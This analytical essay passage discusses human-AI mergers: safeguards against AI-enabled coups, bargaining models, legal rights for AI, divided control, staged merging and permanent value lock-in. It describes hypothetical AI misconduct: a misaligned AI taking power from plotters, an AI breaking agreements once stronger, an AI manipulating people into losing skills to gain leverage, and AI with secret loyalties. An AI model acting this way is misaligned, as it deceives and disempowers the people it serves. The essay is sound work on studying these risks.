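The proposed safeguards would limit the developers as well as the AI. Companies would adopt rules against helping with coups and apply them to their own executives, publish how they want their systems to behave, and let outsiders check those systems for secret loyalties. They would share powerful capabilities with several bodies that could watch one another. Governments would require military AI to obey the law and would buy it from several suppliers, so that no single person could direct enough of it to take over.

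Sharing capabilities also gives more people the chance to misuse them, so this safeguard works best when the recipients are few and accountable. An AI that obeys the law is a weak defense against a government that can change the law first. Still, the safeguards would force plotters to corrupt several institutions instead of one.

A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* adds that people who seized power this way might not keep it. They would have to trust the AI, and they couldn't easily use other humans to control it, so a misaligned system could take over for itself. Plotters who notice this risk therefore have a selfish reason to hesitate.

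### Bargaining over a merger

Even without a coup, people could get poor terms because they needed the merger more than the other side did. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict how two parties would divide the gains from an agreement. He started from a few plausible conditions, such as that the parties waste nothing and that parties in identical positions get identical shares. In a merger, each party's outside option is what it can expect if it refuses or leaves. The only division that meets all of Nash's conditions is the one that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their outside options.

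Suppose a merger is worth 100 in total, and that humans could get *h* without it and the AI could get *a*. If they can divide the total however they like, each receives its outside option plus half of what is left:

humans' share = *h* + (100 − *h* − *a*) / 2 = (100 + *h* − *a*) / 2

| Stage | Humans' outside option | AI's outside option | Left to divide | Humans get | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
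| Early, while AI needs people | 40 | 10 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| Late, when people need AI | 5 | 80 | 15 | 12.5 | 87.5 |

In the late case, people get more than the 5 they could have had alone, so they have a reason to accept. But their share has fallen from 65 to 12.5, although the merger is worth as much as before. If the AI's outside option rose above 95 while people's stayed at 5, there would be no gain left to divide and the AI would have no reason to merge.

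Under this formula, every 10 points added to people's outside option raises their share by 5, even if they never use that option. Keeping skills, tools and institutions that work without AI would therefore help people inside a merger as well as outside one. An AI that encouraged people to forget those skills, so that their outside option fell from 5 to zero, would gain another 2.5 points. Nash's solution doesn't consider how the outside options came about, so the division it produces may be a reasonable prediction without being just.

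For now, a patient who gets an implant is usually dealing with a company. Before surgery, she can choose among several trials or decline them all. Afterwards she can't easily switch, while the company can still deal with others almost as freely as before. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and it's a good reason to agree on repairs and prices before the operation.

### Why an early deal might not last

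If people are stronger early on, they might try to make a 65–35 split permanent. This may fail because of what the political scientist James Fearon calls a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). When power is about to shift and nobody can enforce agreements, the rising side can't credibly promise not to use its future strength. Even if both sides would prefer a binding deal, the declining side may refuse or fight now because it expects the other to break its promise later.

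In the bargaining model, suppose the merger produces 100 in each of two periods. The outside options start at 40 for humans and 10 for the AI. They stay there if humans refuse to merge, but change to the late values after the first period if humans merge. Merging gives humans 65 and then 12.5, a total of 77.5, while refusing gives them 40 twice, or 80. So they refuse, even though the merger would have produced 200 in total and staying separate produces only 100.

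If the AI gave people 70 in the first period instead of 65, they would end up with 82.5 and agree to the deal. But if the late stage lasted ten periods instead of one, people who refused now would get 40 in each of eleven periods, or 440. Merging would bring them only 100 + 10 × 12.5 = 225, even if the AI gave them the entire 100 in the first period. No first-period share would be large enough, because the AI can't hand over in advance what it will produce later.

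The result depends on people being able to stop the shift by refusing to merge. If AI would grow stronger anyway, refusing would give people 40 in the first period and 5 in each later one, a total of 90, while merging on the early terms would give them 190. Most advocates of merging think humanity is in this situation, and if they are right, people should merge and take as much as they can early. But a company or government that wanted people to merge would have a reason to tell them the shift was inevitable.

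### Legal rights for AI

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, propose protecting people by giving AI systems some rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they compare relations between humans and a powerful AI with different goals to a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace to mutual attack. If people can switch the AI off whenever they like, it has little to lose by attacking first. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, much as companies can. Both sides could then gain from trade, and the prospect of many future trades would give them a reason to keep the peace.

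They argue that a right merely not to be harmed would do less than contract rights, because an AI would have little reason to believe that people would respect that right. Contracts can begin with small exchanges that require little trust on either side.

In the bargaining model, if the right to own property raised the AI's early outside option from 10 to 20, people's share would fall from 65 to 60. That loss might be worth accepting if the rights made the AI keep its agreement. But once its outside option had reached 80, an AI that still accepted 35 would give up 45 in every period, so a court would need to impose a penalty larger than that. The threat of losing future trade with people would do little to deter the AI from breaking the agreement, since by then such trade would be worth only 7.5 to it in each period.

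The proposal therefore looks most useful in the years when AI is strong enough to do harm but still needs people. Salib and Goldstein hope that the habit of trading under law will outlast those years. A merger would also complicate the proposal, because a person and an AI that shared one mind might have no separate property to trade. They would need separate accounts, and the human would need a lawyer who didn't work through the shared system.

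### Divided control

The powers in a merger could also be divided among different bodies. A manufacturer might write updates but need an independent inspector's permission to install them, and an organization elected by users could veto changes to the system's aims. A fund that the manufacturer had no access to would pay for repairs and removal, and another company would receive a copy of the software if the manufacturer failed.

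This would delay repairs. When part of the wiring in Noland Arbaugh's implant pulled back from his brain, he needed Neuralink's engineers to act quickly, and a committee could have kept him waiting. The rules could let a manufacturer make urgent changes that expired after 30 days unless the inspector approved them, but they should never let it change the system's aims that way.

Dividing control works only if the bodies are independent. If they all relied on the same AI for advice, whoever controlled that AI would control them all. So would a government that appointed every member. Companies would also resist giving up powers that make them money, so legislators would have to impose most of these rules before the companies became too important to confront.

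### Merging in reversible stages

Another remedy is to merge a little at a time, so that neither side has to trust the other with much. If the AI broke the agreement at one stage, people would stop before the next. Wary traders exchange goods in small lots for the same reason.

Fearon's work shows how a concession of little value can still matter a great deal to the next negotiation. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded several small islands from Finland, along with other territory. The islands weren't worth a war in themselves, but the Finns refused because they feared that Stalin would use any advantage he gained to demand more. The Soviet Union then invaded.

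Suppose each stage of a merger lowers people's outside option by 5 and raises the AI's by 10. If these start at 40 and 10, they reach 5 and 80 after seven stages. People's share starts at 65 and falls by 7.5 at each stage, so after the fourth it is 35, less than the 40 they could have had if they had never merged. They still wouldn't leave, because by then they would get only 20 on their own.

People therefore have to compare their position with the one they started from, and stop while leaving would still restore most of it. It isn't enough that they could bear to leave at each stage, or that they are better off inside than out. In the example, they should stop after the third stage at the latest, unless the next one also rebuilt what they could fall back on if they left.

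People would also have to test whether they could still go back, for instance by running a hospital or part of a power grid without the AI for a week every year. If such a test had become too dangerous to run, they could no longer call the next stage reversible.

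## How a merger could make values permanent

An irreversible merger might also determine what people care about long after everyone who agreed to it was gone. Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values governs the future and nobody can change it in practice.

A society can be stable without being locked in. Americans have kept the same constitution for more than 230 years, but they have amended it 27 times and could replace it. Wide agreement isn't lock-in either, as long as people can still change their minds. Nearly everyone now rejects slavery, yet anyone can read what its defenders wrote and judge the arguments for themselves. Extinction is permanent, but it leaves no human values in force, and another civilization might follow. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance above 50 percent that another species would eventually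 build one if humans died out and most other mammals survived.

MacAskill finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests a state that nobody could leave. A dictator who could repeal his laws but never will has settled the future just as firmly. MacAskill prefers "persistent path-dependence," meaning that an event could easily have gone differently and that its effects on how good the future is last for much of civilization's remaining life.

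### Institutions that don't age

Rulers have often tried to make their beliefs permanent. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but she died in 1558, and within a year her half-sister Elizabeth had outlawed the Mass. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can, would remove the usual reasons such attempts fail.

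Suppose a world government wants to enforce a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, then gives it command of robot police and soldiers. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no fire or bomb can destroy them all. Computers can copy digital information exactly and repair errors. If each of three copies has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a particular bit wrong, a majority vote among them will get it wrong about three times in a million.

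The AGI would still have to learn, and learning might change its aims. So the government would occasionally load the original version and ask whether it approved of what later versions were doing. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what they meant. Such an institution would never age or hand power to a younger generation with different ideas.

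Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution could pursue its agenda for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This would require that someone be able to build AGI and align it precisely, and that the institution have the backing of most of the world's economic and military power and be able to defend itself.

Removing the causes of change matters so much because it lowers *p*, the chance each year that something changes an order. If *p* stays the same from year to year, the chance that the order lasts *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

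| Chance of change each year | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 0.000001% | Almost certain | 99.999% | 99% |

Nobody knows which row would describe an institution that doesn't exist yet, but thinking the first row most likely isn't enough reason to dismiss the danger. If the first row has a 90 percent chance of being right and the third row has a 10 percent chance, the order has about a 10 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, and nearly all of that chance comes from the third row.

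An order also doesn't need to be very secure at the start to last. MacAskill describes leaders who can probably hold power for ten years, use those years to secure the next 20, and use the 20 to secure 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If they have a 95 percent chance of keeping power through each period, they have a 70 percent chance of keeping it through seven periods, which add up to 1,270 years. If each period lasted ten years, with the same 95 percent chance, their chance of keeping power for 1,000 years would be 0.6 percent.

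MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance, or spread, in how good the future could be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity. He presents this figure as his own view and gives no calculation for it.

### Would such an order really last?

Robin Hanson, who forecast a society of uploaded workers, responded to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He argues that living forever doesn't keep values fixed. The values of cities, firms and nations can change even when these institutions outlive everyone in them, and software changes or decays even though it never dies. He therefore thinks MacAskill's argument depends on a single AI improving so fast that it takes over the world, which he considers unlikely.

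Hanson is right that immortality isn't enough to make values permanent. But an AGI, unlike a city's founders, could be restored in its original condition to overrule its successors. It might not be able to do that job well. An AGI from 2040 reloaded in 2540 would find many things its constitution doesn't cover. It couldn't judge them without learning a great deal, and what it learned might change its aims. If it refused to learn, it might follow the constitution's wording in ways that defeat its purpose.

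The philosopher Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects on political grounds that if most of the great powers have to agree on the institution, the danger arises only in something close to world peace, which he thinks utopian. MacAskill's 2025 essay relies less on such an agreement. He says one country could lock in its own order at home, and many countries could keep theirs indefinitely if defense became much easier than attack. He admits that castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until someone invented a way past them, but he thinks such inventions could stop once people had discovered nearly every possible technology.

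Schliesser also denies that technology naturally narrows the range of values. Writing let ideas survive for thousands of years, but it also greatly increased the number of ideas in circulation. This is a good reason to look at who controls AI as well as what it can do, though it doesn't guarantee that control will be widely shared.

### What merging would add

A merger could change what people think, whereas robot police can only stop them from acting on forbidden ideas. The Forethought essay points out that we can currently alter our own beliefs and preferences only clumsily, by finding new friends, following different media, meditating or taking drugs. MacAskill expects that people will one day be able to choose them precisely, starting with digital people, whose minds would be code. A zealot could then make himself unable to doubt his faith. He could also adopt a self-preserving preference,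 such as a desire to obey a particular teacher and to keep that desire.

Someone else could also make a person's values permanent. Jack Rafferty warned in *A new x-risk factor* (2020) that brain interfaces could let a dictatorship monitor its subjects' thoughts and use stimulation to punish dissenting ones or even eliminate them. His journal article, Rafferty (2021), argues that this would significantly raise the risk of global totalitarianism in the near future. That timing is doubtful, because such control needs a cheap interface that reads and writes in fine detail, and Neuralink's present implants send nothing back to the brain. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) predicts that AI-driven systems that both read from and write to the brain will become important within a decade, but the uses it describes are medical, such as tuning neural activity in patients whom other treatments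 haven't helped. Calming a seizure is much easier than finding and removing a political opinion. Superintelligent AI may well come before anyone can do that, in which case interfaces would entrench a dictatorship that already existed.

If the technology did arrive, dissent could disappear without force. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 to wipe out the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, but Catharism survived in parts of Europe for more than a century. A ruler who controlled the updates to merged minds could remove a belief overnight, and the believers might not miss it. MacAskill makes a similar point about beings that a regime designs from scratch. The regime would not need to spy on them, because they would have been built to endorse it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse observe that regimes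 can never be sure human supporters will stay loyal, and that permanent loyalty would be much easier to get from AI. Merging could make people as reliably loyal as AI.

A shared update would also reduce the number of separate attempts to find a mistake. Suppose each person has a one in a million chance each year of thinking of an important new objection to the prevailing morality. Eight billion people thinking independently would produce about 8,000 such objections a year. If an update made everyone think so alike that they all had the same idea together or not at all, they would produce one every million years on average. Merged minds would fall between these extremes, with fewer chances to find a mistake as they shared more.

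Anyone who had not merged could still object, but if everyone had, nobody would be left who remembered holding the old values and could say what had been lost.

### How the wrong values could win

The most familiar danger is a ruler who designs the system to preserve his own values. MacAskill fears that people who become global dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. Even a decent dictator would seldom meet the opposition that makes people reconsider. This kind of lock-in requires AI that does exactly what the ruler wants, so solving alignment would make it easier. *Here Are The Pathways* lists "successful alignment to bad values", along with secret loyalties and surveillance, among the ways a coup could lead to totalitarian rule.

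If alignment fails, an AI could lock in aims that no human ever held. For example, an AI that had learned to value signs of satisfaction might keep producing them in merged people forever, whatever else those people lost. No one would have planned this, so there would be no ruler to overthrow or persuade.

Competition could make values permanent even without a ruler or a disloyal AI, if minds that did nothing but work and expand displaced all the others. Carlsmith asks whether good values could survive competition with such minds even after people had solved alignment. A reader who replied to his talk suggests that they probably could in space, and puts the chance that defense would have the advantage there at about 80 percent, a figure the reader calls very rough.

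A sincere consensus could do as much harm as any of these, and it would be the hardest to recognize because nobody would have a bad motive. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) uses the term "moral incompleteness" for people's inability to state everything they value at any one time. Its example is an AI system from 2026 that takes too little account of digital minds. By 2050, people might regard this as a serious wrong but find the system too entrenched to change.

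Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, and many of its members sincerely believed that they were helping patients by trying to change their sexuality. Their methods didn't work. Gay men and lesbians, including some psychiatrists, campaigned against the classification, and the association dropped it. If doctors in 1960 had been able to edit sexual preferences safely and painlessly, they could have "cured" the people who later showed them they were wrong, and those patients would probably have thanked them.

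### Could merging protect human values?

Advocates can reply that human values are in danger anyway. If AI takes over the economy and the government, unmerged people may have very little say in how either is run, and a merger would at least preserve something human. Suppose a future that people can still shape and revise is worth 100, and that without a merger they have only a 30 percent chance of getting it. Suppose also that merging gives an 80 percent chance of preserving human values, but only as they stand at the time of the merger, and that this outcome is worth 50. Merging is then worth 0.8 × 50 = 40, compared with 30 for refusing, so lock-in could be the better gamble. If the chance without a merger were 50 percent, refusing would be better.

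Both figures for merging are open to doubt. The 80 percent depends on human values surviving contact with a much larger AI, but in a fusion of unequal minds the smaller one's preferences may nearly vanish. The 50 depends on today's values being at least half as good as the ones people might reach if they kept thinking. Two other essays in the same series as *Persistent Path-Dependence* argue, according to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, that the best futures are a narrow target that humanity could easily miss. If they are right, freezing present values could lose much more than half of the future's possible value. Advocates of merging would also have to say whose values it would preserve, since the first to join would probably be richer than most people and more enthusiastic about technology.

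Making human values unchangeable is also an odd way to save them, because people value being able to change their minds. The argument is stronger for a merger that kept human values but left them open to revision, though such a merger would be harder to protect from the pressures that made it seem necessary.

Another reply is that refusing to merge could lock in the present order and its injustices. This would be true of a worldwide ban on merging that AI enforced forever. But people who simply decline can still merge later, while people who have merged irreversibly can't go back. Waiting preserves the choice only if society can still change in the meantime. In his 2022 book, MacAskill compares present society to molten glass that hasn't yet set. Schliesser complains that MacAskill gives no measure of how malleable society is and elsewhere writes of a single global culture. If society is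 already becoming harder to change, waiting protects less than its defenders think, but merging would still close off options that remain.

A merger's most attractive promise is better moral reasoning. Merged minds might see the consequences of their actions more clearly, notice contradictions that we miss, and feel what their decisions did to other people, which could lead to real moral progress. But if nobody can question a premise, better reasoning only applies it more consistently. *The Specification Trap* (2025) acknowledges that it can't say how anyone would tell healthy development in values from drift or manipulation if values have to stay open to change. We would face the same problem in judging whether a merged mind had grown wiser or merely changed.

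Good moral thinking may also depend on other people. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill said that people with total power are less likely to reflect well on their values, because reflection tends to come from dealing with others. Wiblin added that it comes especially from dealing with equals, and a single mind that contained everyone would have none. If merged minds were wiser, they should often be able to explain their conclusions to people who hadn't merged, and they would have little reason to make their first conclusions irreversible.

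### Postponing the steps nobody can undo

The simplest safeguard is to delay. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill imagined a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate what a good life is, for centuries if necessary, before doing anything irreversible. His *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) sets a less demanding goal. Its title refers to an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, even if no one knows yet what that future is.

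Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests giving major new laws an expiry date, so they lapse unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. The founders of Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. MacAskill reports that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

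A law that permitted merging could expire in the same way, but the expiry date would offer little protection if the merger had changed everyone who could vote on renewal. At least some voters would have to be people it hadn't changed. Calendar years might also be the wrong measure, because a digital mind that ran 1,000 times as fast as a brain would live through 20,000 years of thought before a 20-year law expired. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead lapse after a certain amount of computation.

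About 60 million people die each year, so if uploading really allowed people to survive, a ten-year delay could mean hundreds of millions of deaths that uploading might have prevented. Letting dying volunteers upload first would reduce the number of deaths without requiring anyone to fix their values forever.

Delay could also fail if one country waits while another goes ahead. MacAskill is moderately hopeful that this can be avoided, because he thinks American and Chinese leaders would both dislike an economy that doubled every six months and would each soon find out if the other cheated. He is less hopeful about limits on software, which are much harder to enforce than limits on chips or power stations. Hanson's more basic objection is that a power strong enough to make the whole world wait and reflect could also lock in its own values, a risk he thinks MacAskill overlooked.

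### Keeping several communities apart

Separate communities could try different kinds of merger, or none, and learn from one another's mistakes. They would also make it harder for one ruler to take control of everything. MacAskill told Wiblin that any single democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian while it develops superintelligence, but that five countries building it together are unlikely all to do so. If each country had an independent 20 percent chance of turning authoritarian, there would be about a 0.03 percent chance that all five would and a 67 percent chance that at least one would. The remaining democracies would therefore need to be able to resist any country that turned. If the countries shared an AI with a secret loyalty, they would lose most of this protection.

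If communities stayed separate, some would treat their own members badly, and outsiders would have to decide whether to step in. The communities might also fight each other. MacAskill admires China's Hundred Schools of Thought as a period when many philosophies competed, and Schliesser points out that historians also call it the Warring States period. Schliesser thinks a society can sustain diversity without permanent war, but only if it has institutions designed for that purpose, and he faults MacAskill for saying little about them.

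MacAskill has also suggested limiting how large any country may grow, which could stop a single community from absorbing the others. Somebody would have to enforce that limit. Hanson thinks that competition may eventually make values converge, but that a central authority with the power to regulate competition would make them converge much faster. MacAskill acknowledged a "huge tension" between his fear of concentrated power and his work on designing an international project to build superintelligence. He defends the project mainly as safer than one run by the United States alone.

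Values could become permanent even in a peaceful world of many communities. If no community could conquer another, and each had edited its members to love its own way of life, the world would contain many sets of values, but none would ever change. For values to remain open to change, people would have to be able to move between communities and to hear and understand outside criticism.

### Unmerged people as a check

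People who never merged could serve as a comparison group. If merged people said they no longer missed privacy, solitude or some old form of love, the unmerged could say whether these still seemed worth having. Chin and colleagues count the inability to change goals as one way of losing control. A society that could no longer change its goals might not notice, so it would help to have people outside it who could.

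To judge merged minds independently, unmerged people would need their own schools, archives and ways of finding out what those minds were doing. If they learned everything from the AI they were supposed to judge, they would mostly repeat what it told them. They might also wrongly reject something excellent because they couldn't understand it. And merged people could ignore them, as governments have often ignored small minorities.

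Unmerged people would be harder to ignore if they had a veto over irreversible steps, but they could then hold back billions of merged people out of habit or fear. A better rule might let them delay such a step for a fixed period and demand a public explanation. It would also be wrong to keep anyone unmerged because others found it useful, so the group would have to consist of volunteers whose children could leave. The group, and the check it provides, might therefore disappear within a few generations.

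All these safeguards face what MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox. People may have to make some institutions permanent to prevent a worse and more complete lock-in. He told Wiblin that he would rather lock in a process for deciding than a particular outcome, much as the US Constitutional Convention did. Germany's constitution is a useful model of how little such a process might need to make permanent. Parliament cannot amend it to abolish human dignity or democracy, but its last article lets the German people replace the whole document by a free decision.

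For merged minds, the equivalent would be a permanent ban on removing anyone's ability to doubt, hear objections or leave. Even this would restrict someone's freedom, because a zealot who wanted to make his faith unshakeable would have to live with the risk that he might one day change his mind.
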